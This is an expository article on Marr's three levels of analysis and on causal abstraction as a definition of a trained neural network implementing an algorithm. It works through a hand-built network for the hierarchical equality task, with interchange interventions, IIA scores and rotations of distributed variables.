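# Marr's levels of analysis and causal abstraction in trained neural networks

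## Marr's three levels and what a trained network is

Marr's levels of analysis are three ways of explaining a system that processes information, such as a brain, a cash register or a computer program. David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked on vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that fully understanding such a system requires knowing what it computes and why, what steps it follows to do so, and how a physical device carries out those steps. Cognitive scientists have long used this scheme. Researchers who study artificial neural networks have adopted it more recently, because they too have systems that work but no explanation of how. Some of them propose using causal abstraction, a mathematical theory of when a simple causal model faithfully simplifies a detailed one, to define what it means for a trained network to carry out a particular algorithm.

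### The three levels

Marr came to the scheme partly through disappointment with his own work. In 1969 he had published a theory of the cerebellum as a memory device for learning motor skills. He later reflected that even if the theory was right, it did not explain how to program a mechanical arm. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision*, Marr (1982) concluded more generally that recordings from neurons show what cells do but not why they do it. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, because the shape of a feather makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics.

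The first version of Marr's scheme had four levels. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio, 1976) listed the nature of the computation, the algorithms that implement it, the particular mechanisms to which an algorithm is committed, and the hardware. Mechanisms included adders, multipliers and memories, and hardware meant the transistors or neurons underneath. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Poggio (2012) recalled that the list came out of long discussions in the spring of 1976. These started from a division that he and Werner Reichardt had used for the fly's visual system, into cells and circuits, algorithms, and behavior. Marr insisted on replacing behavior with computation. *Vision* then merged mechanisms and hardware into one level, leaving the three that people now cite.

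Marr explained the three levels with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, he asked what the goal of the computation is, why it is appropriate, and what logic underlies the strategy for carrying it out. The register performs addition, which maps a pair of numbers to a single number, such as 3 and 4 to 7, and has the same properties in any numeral system. To explain why the register adds instead of multiplying, Marr pointed to what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether shoppers split them into two piles and pay for each separately, and returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. He wrote that these conditions define addition. They exclude multiplication but don't quite define addition, since arithmetic on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, also satisfies them.

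At the algorithmic level, Marr asked what representation the register uses for its input and output, and what algorithm turns one into the other. He defined a representation as a formal scheme that makes certain information explicit. Thirty-seven, for example, is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but harder to see whether it is a power of two, and binary does the reverse. According to Marr, most cash registers use Arabic numerals and the method that children learn at school. To add 37 and 48, the machine adds 7 and 8, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 3, 4 and the carried 1 to get 8, giving 85. The choice of numerals belongs at this level because, as Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) point out in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, the computational level settles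 only that the inputs and outputs stand for numbers.

The implementational level describes how a physical device can realize the representation and the algorithm. One cash register uses wires and transistors, while another is mechanical. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same algorithm as a cash register in a very different medium. Marr's most colorful example was a tic-tac-toe machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set for children. It ran a more or less standard algorithm that cannot lose.

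Just as one algorithm can run in several media, several algorithms can compute one function. A machine could add 37 and 48 by starting at 37 and counting up 48 times, or by looking up the pair in a stored table of sums. Both methods give 85, so a customer who saw only the receipt could not tell which one the machine had used. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, gave the example of the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies and has the same mathematics however it is computed. An engineer with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will use the fast Fourier transform algorithm, while an engineer with a laser and photographic plates will use an optical method that works on the whole signal in parallel.

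The example also shows that the levels depend on one another to some extent, since the hardware affects which algorithm is sensible. In *Vision* Marr described them as "coupled, but only loosely". Connections are plentiful in a brain, outnumbering nerve cells by about ten thousand to one, so parallel algorithms suit it. In the conventional computers of his day, the number of connections was comparable to the number of gates, and it often made more sense to work serially. But he thought there was a wide choice at every level, and that an observation might need explaining at only one or two of them. For example, the afterimage from staring at a light bulb has to do with the physical machinery of the eye. Explaining the Necker cube, a line drawing that flips between two three-dimensional interpretations, requires some mention of those interpretations, however well one knows the neurons.

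In Marr's own work on stereo vision, the algorithm changed while the computational-level theory of what it had to achieve stayed the same. In 1976 he and Poggio published an algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes to recover depth. Experiments on what people can and cannot see then persuaded them that the brain does not use it, and in 1979 they proposed another. Marr explained that behavioral evidence like this can sometimes help because different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need.

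Scientists often use the word *level* for sizes of things, so that an organ is at a higher level than its cells. Bechtel and Shagrir call those levels of organization and contrast them with Marr's levels of analysis. All three of Marr's explanations concern the same register, so the computational level is not the whole machine, with the transistors as its lowest level. One could ask the same three questions about only the part that handles the carried digit: what it computes, by what steps and in what medium. Bechtel and Shagrir also explain what the algorithmic level adds to a full list of parts, namely the pattern of organization that would give the same result with other parts. In their example from molecular biology, two elements that inhibit each other can form a switch that takes a strong signal to turn on and stays on until the signal has dropped well below that strength. A biologist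 who knows this can predict the behavior of many different gene networks without simulating each one molecule by molecule.

### Neural networks and language models

An artificial neural network is a large arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers. Its input is a list of numbers, which may encode the brightness of the points in an image or the words of a sentence. Its basic element is the unit, also called a neuron because the first such models, in the 1940s, were simplified pictures of nerve cells. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the products and another adjustable number called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves the others unchanged. For example, if a neuron with ReLU has weights 1 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, the inputs 2 and 3 give a sum of −0.5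 and an output of 0, while the inputs 3 and 2 give an output of 1.5. This output is called the neuron's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations depend on the input.

Neurons come in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Gardos (2026), in *Neural Networks I*, a set of course slides from Boston University, writes the computation of the first layer as

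h₁ = f(β₀ + Ω₀x)

where x is the list of inputs, Ω₀ a table of weights, β₀ the list of biases, f the simple function and h₁ the list of activations. The next layer is h₂ = f(β₁ + Ω₁h₁), and so on up to the output. Layers between input and output are hidden layers. A network of this plain kind is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The function f matters more than it may seem to: without it, any stack of layers would reduce to a single multiplication and addition, and depth would gain nothing.

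Engineers set a network's weights through training rather than by hand. They start from more or less random values, run the network on examples and measure its errors with a formula called the loss. Then they apply gradient descent, which the University of Washington's *Neural Networks* slides describe as taking small steps in the direction of steepest descent. For every weight, a computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. If all goes well, the network gives good answers after many such steps.

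A language model is a network trained to predict text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, define it as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In practice the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In their example, a model receives "So long and thanks for" and gives *all* a probability of 0.44, *the* 0.33, *your* 0.15 and *that* 0.08. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The first and largest stage of training uses running text, mostly from the web. After each wrong prediction, gradient descent adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters (weights and biases), and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. The biggest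 models have many trillions of parameters.

Nearly all of these models have an architecture called the transformer. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it as a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks with the same layout. The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector then passes up through the blocks, and each component in a block reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. Engineers call this running sum the residual stream. Two kinds of component do most of the work:

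- An attention head brings in information from earlier tokens. From the current token it computes a vector called the query, and from the current token and every earlier one a key and a value. The better a token's key matches the query, the more weight that token's value gets in a weighted sum, which the head passes on. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", a head working on *it* may give most of the weight to *chicken* and *road*, the two things that *it* could refer to. A layer has several heads, each with its own weights.
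- An MLP layer works on one token's vector at a time. It is a small network with a single hidden layer, of the kind described above. In the original transformer of 2017 the vectors had 512 numbers and the hidden layer of each MLP had 2,048 neurons.

After the last block, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

### The missing algorithm

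Anyone who has a trained network's weights can read every one, record every activation on any input, and change either and run the network again. Neuroscientists can do very little of this with a human brain. *Mechanistic?* (2024), an essay on what researchers mean by "mechanistic" explanations of networks, says that causal intervention lets researchers study networks with a rigor that isn't possible for the brain.

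Yet nobody has written the algorithm down. One could learn how a cash register works from its engineer or its plans, but the people who built a language model wrote only the architecture, the loss and the training procedure, and gradient descent produced the rest. In Marr's terms, as Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) explain in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, analysis can start at the computational level because humans define the training objective explicitly, but the representations and algorithms come out of training and no one specified them in advance. The objective can explain a good deal by itself. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and only 17% of the time when it was 29. They attribute this to 30 being more common in text, since training on next-token prediction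 favors common continuations. A program that went through the letters one by one would have no such preference, so the result is evidence against that algorithm, but it does not show which steps GPT-4 took instead.

A network's architecture specifies every multiplication and addition, but this doesn't tell us what algorithm the network learned. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that without some interpretation, we can only give the trivial answer that the vectors are the representations and the whole pass from input to output is the algorithm. Two transformers of the same size, one trained to add numbers and the other to translate French, perform the same multiplications and additions in the same order and differ only in their weights. An account of the algorithm that fits both equally well leaves out whatever makes one of them an adder. Some earlier writers applied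 Marr's scheme to learning and treated the training procedure, such as gradient descent, as the algorithmic level. That is a good use of the scheme, and Poggio has argued that learning deserves a level of its own, but the training procedure is different from the algorithm the trained network carries out.

Reading the activations one at a time does not solve the problem either, because researchers generally expect a network to spread a single concept over many neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which presents the theory as a foundation for this kind of research, calls the low-level details of a network "known, but opaque". It compares the researcher to a cognitive scientist who can describe the brain cell by cell or record what people do, but wants something in between. It also warns against just-so stories, neat algorithms that fit the network's outputs but have no connection with what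 happens inside it.

Causal abstraction offers a test of whether an algorithm really describes a network, but it is disputed whether the test serves the purpose Marr gave to his algorithmic level. One open question is whether knowing only which outputs go with which inputs counts as knowledge at the computational level or falls short even of that. Another is whether experiments on the inside of a network can show which of two algorithms it uses when both give the same answer to every question, and whether such experiments ever leave just one candidate. A language model might also do arithmetic by adding up the effects of many crude rules of thumb, and it is not obvious that such a system has an algorithm in Marr's sense. These questions reflect a more basic doubt about whether Marr's scheme, which he explained with machines that people had designed, suits a computation that came out of training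 and is spread across billions of weights.

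## Causal abstraction defined on a small network

According to the theory of causal abstraction, a network carries out an algorithm when a causal model of the network matches a causal model of the algorithm. The network's model has a variable for every neuron, while the algorithm's has only a handful. The models must match both when they run undisturbed and when someone changes a value partway through the computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets out the definitions on a network of thirteen neurons, which is small enough to check by hand.

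### The task and its algorithm

The hierarchical equality task presents two pairs of objects. The correct answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs, and no otherwise. For example, the answer is yes for two diamonds followed by two smiling faces, and also for a circle and a square followed by a star and a cross. It is no for two diamonds followed by a smiling face and a frowning one. The psychologist David Premack introduced the task in 1983. Researchers have used it to test abstract thought because solving it requires recognizing a relation between relations. Geiger and colleagues report that humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, while pigeons have not shown success. Children can do it from about the age of two, but only with some help from symbols. Some theorists argued that neural networks would not generalize properly on such tasks.

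There is an obvious way to solve it: compare the first two objects, compare the second two, then compare the two results. Geiger and colleagues write this algorithm as a circuit of three XNOR gates. An XNOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 when they differ. If A₁ to A₄ stand for the four objects, each coded as 0 or 1, the circuit is

B₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂)  B₂ = XNOR(A₃, A₄)  C = XNOR(B₁, B₂)

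B₁ is 1 if the items in the first pair are the same, B₂ is 1 if the items in the second pair are the same, and C is the answer, where 1 means yes.

The circuit is an example of a causal model. A causal model M = (V, F) consists of a set V of variables, each with its possible values, and a set F of rules, one for each variable, that determine the variable's value from the values of other variables. The rules for A₁ to A₄ are constants, which the user overrides to supply an input. To run the model, we start from the inputs and work forward until every variable has a value. Run(M) is the complete list of these values. For the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the values in the first pair are the same and those in the second pair are different, so B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and C = 0.

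A hard intervention replaces the rules of one or more variables with constants. If we hold B₂ at 1 while the input is still (1, 1, 1, 0), A₃ and A₄ no longer affect B₂, and C becomes XNOR(1, 1) = 1, although the correct answer for this input is 0. Supplying an input is also a hard intervention, on the variables A₁ to A₄. A causal model therefore determines both the output for each input and what the output would be if its internal variables had been different. In the formulas below, "M with i" means the model M after an intervention i.

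### The hand-built network

The network has four input neurons X₁ to X₄, two hidden layers of four neurons each, here called H₁ to H₄ and K₁ to K₄, and one output neuron Y. Geiger and colleagues give its weights as three matrices. Written out neuron by neuron, they come to the following rules, in which ReLU again turns negative numbers into zero:

H₁ = ReLU(X₁ − X₂)  H₂ = ReLU(X₂ − X₁)  H₃ = ReLU(X₃ − X₄)  H₄ = ReLU(X₄ − X₃)

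K₁ = ReLU(H₁ + H₂ − H₃ − H₄)  K₂ = ReLU(H₃ + H₄ − H₁ − H₂)  K₃ = ReLU(H₁ + H₂)  K₄ = ReLU(H₃ + H₄)

Y = ReLU(K₁ + K₂ − 0.99K₃ − 0.99K₄)

The network's answer is yes if Y is zero and no if Y is positive.

These rules are easier to follow in terms of two sums. At most one of H₁ and H₂ can be positive, so H₁ + H₂ is the size of the difference between the first two inputs. Call it s₁, and call H₃ + H₄, the difference within the second pair, s₂. Then K₁ + K₂ is the gap between s₁ and s₂, K₃ is s₁ and K₄ is s₂, so that

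Y = ReLU(|s₁ − s₂| − 0.99(s₁ + s₂))

If the items match in both pairs, the gap and the amount subtracted from it are both zero, so the answer is yes. If they match in only one pair, the gap is 1 and subtracting 0.99 leaves 0.01, so the answer is no. If they match in neither pair, the gap is 0, subtracting 1.98 gives −1.98, and ReLU turns this into zero, so the answer is yes.

The last two weights must be negative, so any version that prints them as 0.99 is missing the minus signs. With +0.99, the network would output 1.98 whenever both pairs were different and give the wrong answer on four of the sixteen possible inputs. *Causal Abstraction* uses the factor −(1 − ε) in the same output rule for a larger network, where ε is a small positive number. The weights must also be slightly smaller than 1 in magnitude, because at exactly −1 the subtraction would cancel the gap when only one pair was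 different.

If the inputs are only 0 and 1, the gap between s₁ and s₂ is enough without the subtraction. The subtraction matters when the inputs can be other numbers. For the input (3, 0, 1, 0), the numbers in each pair are different, so the correct answer is yes, but the differences are 3 and 1, which leaves a gap of 2. Subtracting 0.99 × 4 = 3.96 brings the total below zero, so the output is yes. This works until one difference is more than 199 times the other.

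### When the circuit is a faithful simplification

To compare the two models, we need two maps. The alignment map τ converts a complete state of the network into a complete state of the circuit. The intervention map ω converts interventions on the network into interventions on the circuit. If N is the network and M the circuit, M is an exact transformation of N when, for every intervention i that ω covers,

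τ(Run(N with i)) = Run(M with ω(i))

On the left side, we intervene on the network, run it, and convert its final state. On the right, we convert the intervention and then run the circuit. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe these as two routes from the detailed model up to the simple one, and say that under this condition "you end up at the same place".

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) introduced exact transformation in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. Their models included random factors, so their definition compares probability distributions, which is unnecessary for the networks considered here. They required every intervention on the simple model to have at least one counterpart in the detailed one. They also required ω to preserve which interventions are part of others. For example, removing one light bulb is part of removing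 two, so the counterpart of removing one must be part of the counterpart of removing two.

Exact transformation is too permissive, as Beckers and Halpern show with two models of the variables X₁ and X₂. In the first model X₂ copies X₁, and in the second an outside factor sets X₂ and X₁ has no effect on it. Suppose the only interventions allowed are setting X₁ in the first model and setting both variables to the same value in the second. After any allowed intervention the two variables are equal in both models, so each model counts as an exact transformation of the other, even though X₁ causes X₂ only in the first. This happens because the definition lets anyone choose ω freely, and here ω matches setting one variable with setting both. Beckers and Halpern therefore made τ determine ω.

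They also defined constructive abstraction, which they expected to be the most useful notion in practice. It makes precise an older idea, which they credit to Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona among others, of clustering many fine-grained "micro-variables" into a few "macro-variables". Each variable of the simple model has its own group of variables in the detailed model. The groups don't overlap, and some detailed variables may belong to no group. A separate map for each group converts the group's values into values of the simple variable, and these maps together make up τ. The simple model is a constructive abstraction if it is also an exact transformation under τ and the matching ω, which covers interventions that set whole groups.

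For the circuit and the network, Geiger and colleagues choose these groups and maps:

| Variable in the circuit | Group in the network | Map |
|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄ | X₁, X₂, X₃, X₄, one each | same value |
| B₁ | H₁ and H₂ | 1 if H₁ = H₂, otherwise 0 |
| B₂ | H₃ and H₄ | 1 if H₃ = H₄, otherwise 0 |
| C | Y | 1 if Y ≤ 0, otherwise 0 |
| none | K₁, K₂, K₃, K₄ | left out |

*Causal Abstraction* proves that three operations are enough to build any such matching. In this example, they turn the thirteen neurons into the circuit's seven variables. Marginalization removes K₁ through K₄ and links H₁ through H₄ directly to Y, leaving nine variables. Variable merge joins H₁ with H₂ and H₃ with H₄, leaving seven. Value merge then treats some values as the same. If the objects in the first pair differ, H₁ and H₂ are either 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, depending on which object has the larger code, and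 both cases become B₁ = 0.

Merging values is safe only when they have the same effects later in the computation. In this network they do, because the next layer depends only on the sum H₁ + H₂. Rubenstein and colleagues describe a merger that failed in medicine. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a single cause of heart disease, but some experiments found that raising it increased the disease while others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which the consensus holds to be harmful, and HDL, which it holds to be protective. Two diets could raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects, so knowing only the total is not enough to predict the effect of changing it.

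### Interchange interventions

Checking every possible intervention is impractical for a real network, and a researcher usually doesn't know in advance which hidden values stand for "same". An interchange intervention gets around this by copying a value from another run. It takes two inputs, called the base and the source. The researcher runs the network on the source and records the values of some group of neurons, then runs it on the base while holding that group at the recorded values. In symbols, for a group G, a base b and a source s,

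Run(N with input b and G ← G(s))

where G(s) is the value that G takes on input s. The researcher does the same in the algorithm with the matching variable and compares the two outputs. Researchers who work on language models often call the operation on the network activation patching.

Take (1, 1, 1, 0) as the base and (0, 1, 1, 1) as the source, and copy B₁ in the circuit and its group, H₁ and H₂, in the network:

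| Run | H₁ to H₄ | K₁ to K₄ | Y | Network's answer | B₁, B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Source (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Base with B₁, or H₁ and H₂, from the source | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes | 0, 0 | 1 |

Only the second pair is different in the base, and only the first in the source, so the answer is no in both runs. After the copying, the circuit has B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 0, as it would if both pairs were different, and its answer changes to yes. In the network, K₁ and K₂ fall to zero while K₃ and K₄ are both 1. The sum going into Y is −1.98, so Y is zero and the network's answer is also yes. Since both original runs gave no, the agreement does not come simply from one run's answer carrying over to the other.

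The circuit and the network also agree on all the other interchange interventions. There are 256 combinations of base and source for copying B₁, another 256 for copying B₂, and 4,096 for copying both from separate sources. Whatever we copy, the output depends only on s₁ and s₂, which can each be only 0 or 1, so the three cases worked out for Y above cover every intervention. *Causal Abstraction* reports the same result for a larger hand-built version with eight input neurons and three shapes. That version has 81³, or 531,441, interventions that copy two values from separate sources, and the accompanying code confirms that the algorithm matches the network exactly.

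If a researcher matches B₁ with the wrong group of units, such as H₁ alone, the network and the circuit give different outputs after the intervention. In the example, H₁ is 0 in both the base and the source, so copying it changes nothing and the network still gives a no, while the circuit gives a yes. The match fails because H₁ is 0 both when the two values in the first pair are the same and when the pair is (0, 1). B₁ differs between these cases, so no map from H₁ can give the correct value of B₁ in both.

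### Scoring a partial match

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, turns such tests into a score. It is the share of interchange interventions after which the two outputs agree:

IIA = (number of interventions i for which the output of τ(Run(N with i)) equals the output of Run(M with ω(i))) ÷ (number of interventions tried)

A more general version of interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) gives some interventions more weight than others. If the base and the source are always the same input, copying activations from the source to the base changes nothing, and IIA is simply how often the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

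Matching B₁ with H₁ and H₂ gives an IIA of 100%. Matching it with H₁ alone, which is plainly wrong, still gives 176 agreements out of 256, or about 69%. Copying a neuron with no effect on the output would score 50%, because the base and the source have the same value of B₁ half the time. An IIA score on a task with two possible answers therefore means little without the score of a useless match for comparison.

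The 69% is an average, and H₁'s accuracy depends on the first pair of the source. H₁ gives the right result every time if that pair is (1, 0), three times in four if its two values are equal, and one time in four if it is (0, 1). A researcher who used only sources beginning with (1, 0) would therefore have given H₁ a perfect score. Because of this kind of variation, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) divides the inputs into those that a proposed algorithm fits well and those that it does not, instead of relying on a single overall score. *PLOT* (2026) makes the general point that a high IIA supports a match on the pairs tested but does not by itself establish a constructive abstraction.

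Approximate abstraction replaces the yes-or-no condition with a number that measures how closely the two sides of the exact-transformation equation agree over a chosen set of interventions. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) uses the largest distance between the two sides, while interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the fraction of interventions for which the outputs are equal.

Even a perfect score covers only hidden values that some input produces. With inputs of 0 and 1, H₁ and H₂ are never both 1. If we set both to 1 and set H₃ and H₄ to 0, then Y = 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and the network's answer is no. The map in the table gives B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 1, for which the circuit's answer is yes. Geiger and colleagues avoid this conflict by leaving the map undefined for values that never occur, whereas Beckers and Halpern required a map that covers every value. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal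 and Compositional Abstraction*, call the restricted condition interchange abstraction and treat it as weaker than constructive abstraction. They note that the field still has no unified formalism and no consensus on which notion suits which situation. A claim that an algorithm is a constructive abstraction of a network may therefore cover every internal state or only those that real inputs produce.

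### Variables spread across neurons

The hand-built network keeps each quantity in its own neurons because people designed it with the algorithm in mind. Gradient descent need not produce this arrangement, because the usual loss does not reward it. The next layer does not require it either, since its weighted sums can recover a quantity from a mixture of neurons. Geiger and colleagues trace the expectation of overlapping encodings to neural network research in the 1980s.

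A small change to the example shows why this defeats grouping. Imagine a network that solves the same task with only two hidden neurons, which hold the sum and the difference of s₁ and s₂:

G₁ = s₁ + s₂  G₂ = s₂ − s₁  Y = ReLU(|G₂| − 0.99G₁)

Its answers are the same as before. On the base (1, 1, 1, 0), s₁ is 0 and s₂ is 1, so G₁ = 1 and G₂ = 1. On the source (0, 1, 1, 1), G₁ = 1 and G₂ = −1. Copying B₁ from the source should change the answer to yes. But copying G₁ changes nothing, and copying G₂ or both neurons reproduces the source state. Y stays at 0.01 in every case, so the answer stays no. Neither neuron alone holds B₁, although it can be computed from the two together.

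The remedy is to describe the network in other variables before grouping them. A translation is a reversible map ρ from the values of the old variables to the values of new ones, so it loses no information. If F stands for all the rules of the old model applied at once, the rules of the translated model are

F*(v) = ρ(F(ρ⁻¹(v)))

To find the new values, we convert the new variables back into the old ones, apply the old rules, and convert the results into the new variables. Here the translation is S₁ = (G₁ − G₂)/2 and S₂ = (G₁ + G₂)/2, which is a 45-degree rotation with a change of scale. Under the translated network's rules, S₁ is the difference within the first pair and S₂ is the difference within the second. Grouping is now simple, because B₁ is 1 when S₁ is 0 and B₂ is 1 when S₂ is 0.

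The interchange intervention also works in the new variables. On the base, S₁ = 0 and S₂ = 1, and on the source, S₁ = 1 and S₂ = 0. Copying S₁ from the source into the base gives S₁ = 1 and S₂ = 1. Translating back gives G₁ = 2 and G₂ = 0, so neither neuron has its base or source value. Then Y = ReLU(0 − 1.98) = 0 and the answer is yes, as the circuit requires. *Causal Abstraction* calls this a distributed interchange intervention. In a trained network, nobody knows the right rotation beforehand, and distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for learning it.

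Setting S₁ to 1 while leaving S₂ alone means setting G₁ to 1 + S₂ and G₂ to S₂ − 1. This is not a hard intervention on the original neurons, because S₂ still depends on what the old rules produce. *Causal Abstraction* therefore allows a more general operation, the interventional, which makes new rules out of old ones. One of its examples fixes a single digit of a number, whereas a hard intervention could only replace the whole number. If a variable's rule would give 374, fixing the tens digit at 0 makes it 304, and the other two digits still come from the old rule.

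Some interventionals don't work like setting a variable. Reversing a yes-or-no rule is an interventional, but doing it twice restores the original rule, whereas setting a variable to 1 twice leaves it at 1. *Causal Abstraction* therefore selects sets of interventionals that obey the same two laws as hard interventions. When two of them act on different variables, their order makes no difference, and when they act on the same variable, the later one replaces the earlier. Fixing digits satisfies both laws, and so does setting S₁ or S₂. In general, every translation comes with a set of interventionals that act on the old model exactly as hard interventions act on the new one.

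*Causal Abstraction* makes its main theoretical contribution by extending the theory to overlapping, distributed variables in this way. Earlier definitions could describe overlap but handled it awkwardly. Beckers and Halpern considered a grid of 100 by 100 black and white pixels with two summary variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so turning the whole upper half black also makes at least 2,500 pixels of the left half black. They found that one could intervene on both counts together but not on either alone. In the two-neuron network, by contrast, S₁ and S₂ can vary independently even though both depend on both neurons, and a translation allows one to be set without the other. Lorenz and Tull have since given a general definition of abstractions that begin with such a translation.

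Geiger and colleagues combine the two steps into abstraction-under-translation:

M is an abstraction-under-translation of N if M is a constructive abstraction of ρ(N) for some permitted translation ρ

We first describe the network in new variables without losing information, then group those variables and drop details until only the algorithm remains. They propose this as the definition of implementing an algorithm. For a network trained on the hierarchical equality task, they report that grouping the neurons directly did not yield the XNOR circuit, but rotating a hidden layer first was enough.

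Under this definition, whether a circuit implements an algorithm can depend on which translations are permitted, and researchers disagree about which ones should be. Geiger and colleagues describe another circuit for the same task, in which D₁ compares the first pair, D₂ is already the answer to the whole task, and C copies D₂. No variable holds the comparison of the second pair, but XNOR(D₁, D₂) always equals it, so replacing D₂ with this quantity is a reversible change of variables that turns the circuit into the original one. To set B₁ to 1 in the new circuit, we have to hold D₁ at 1 and also give D₂ a new rule, XNOR(A₃, A₄). If the definition permits such translations, this circuit also implements the original algorithm.

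## How causal abstraction is matched to Marr's levels

Abstraction-under-translation relates a detailed causal model to a simple one. Its definition does not mention levels, so connecting it with Marr requires assigning each model to one of his levels. None of the main papers does this for all three levels, so a reader has to assemble the full proposal from several works.

### What each source says about Marr

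*Causal Abstraction* comes closest to stating the match. It identifies Marr's algorithmic level with the study of the processes that lie between a network's weights and its overall input-output function. This suggests that the weights are the implementational level and the input-output function is the computational level, but the paper doesn't state either.

Geiger and colleagues link the two models by holding that a system implements an algorithm when the algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of the system. They intend this to apply to brains as well as artificial networks. They cite Marr only for the point that people describe computations in varying detail. Their example describes training at three degrees of detail, which are not Marr's three levels. Stochastic gradient descent is a general method, Adam is a version of it that specifies one way of updating the weights, and a working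 program must also set the learning rate, which controls the size of the steps.

Millière and Buckner (2024) write in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that mechanistic interpretability "specifically targets the algorithmic level of analysis". For them, an algorithmic explanation traces the flow of information through a network and the operations performed on it, leaving out engineering details. It should also let us predict what would happen if someone changed an input or a component. A causal model does all of this, and they describe interchange interventions as a common way of finding the relevant components. But they don't define what it is to implement an algorithm.

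*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* splits Marr's algorithmic level into two research tasks. Semantic interpretation aims to identify the properties a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation aims to identify the operations it performs on them. The paper suggests that causal abstraction could unite the two, because the variables of a causal model can stand for the representations and the links between variables can stand for the operations. According to the paper, the experiments available in 2024 had either used small networks and simplified tasks or intervened in a single layer, so they had not yet shown how a full-sized model transforms representations from layer to layer.

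The proposal places a network's activations at the implementational level and a simple causal model at the algorithmic level, and links the two by abstraction-under-translation. It places the input-output function at or near the computational level.

Others have tried to make Marr's scheme precise by different means. *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* (2022) calls the levels "only very informally defined" and uses category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them. *Marr's three levels for embryonic development* (2025) applies the scheme to how an embryo forms its pattern of tissues. It formalizes the computational level as a quantity to be optimized, such as the information cells have about their position, and the algorithmic level as a dynamical system, a set of rules for how a state changes over time. Such an objective helps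 explain why a system computes what it does, which a causal model of the steps leaves out.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, do formalize all three levels together, in a report on whether AI systems could be conscious. They treat each level as a space of possible states and connect the spaces with two maps:

g: S(implementational) → S(algorithmic)  h: S(algorithmic) → S(computational)

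Both maps are many-to-one, so many implementational states can share an algorithmic state, but each implementational state has only one. Philosophers say that the algorithmic state supervenes on the implementational state, and physicists call the grouping of states coarse-graining.

This requires much less than causal abstraction does. Any function gives identical outputs for identical inputs, so any way of grouping states passes. Suppose we describe the hand-built network for the hierarchical equality task by H₁ and H₃ alone. Both are 0 on the input (0, 0, 0, 0), where the answer is yes, and both are 0 on (0, 1, 0, 0), where the answer is no. In this coarser description, the deterministic network seems to answer at random. *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics* (2015) makes the general point that coarse-graining need not preserve determinism. The description would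 fail as a causal abstraction because the simple model must predict what the detailed one does, including after interventions.

It is also ambiguous whether the maps group whole machines or the states of one machine. Chandaria and colleagues explain the algorithmic level as grouping all implementations that run the same algorithm, but their formula, read literally, groups the momentary states of a single machine. Causal abstraction handles the two separately, using the map τ to convert the states and then the exact-transformation condition to determine whether the machine as a whole runs the algorithm.

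### The argument and its premises

The case for the proposal rests on five claims:

1. We can write an algorithm as a causal model.
2. A trained network is also a causal model.
3. A system implements an algorithm when its causal structure mirrors the algorithm's.
4. Abstraction-under-translation says exactly what this mirroring consists of.
5. An algorithm that a network implements in this sense is what Marr was looking for at the algorithmic level.

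Geiger and colleagues defend or assume the first four. The last comes from *Causal Abstraction* and from Millière and Buckner, who assert it in passing.

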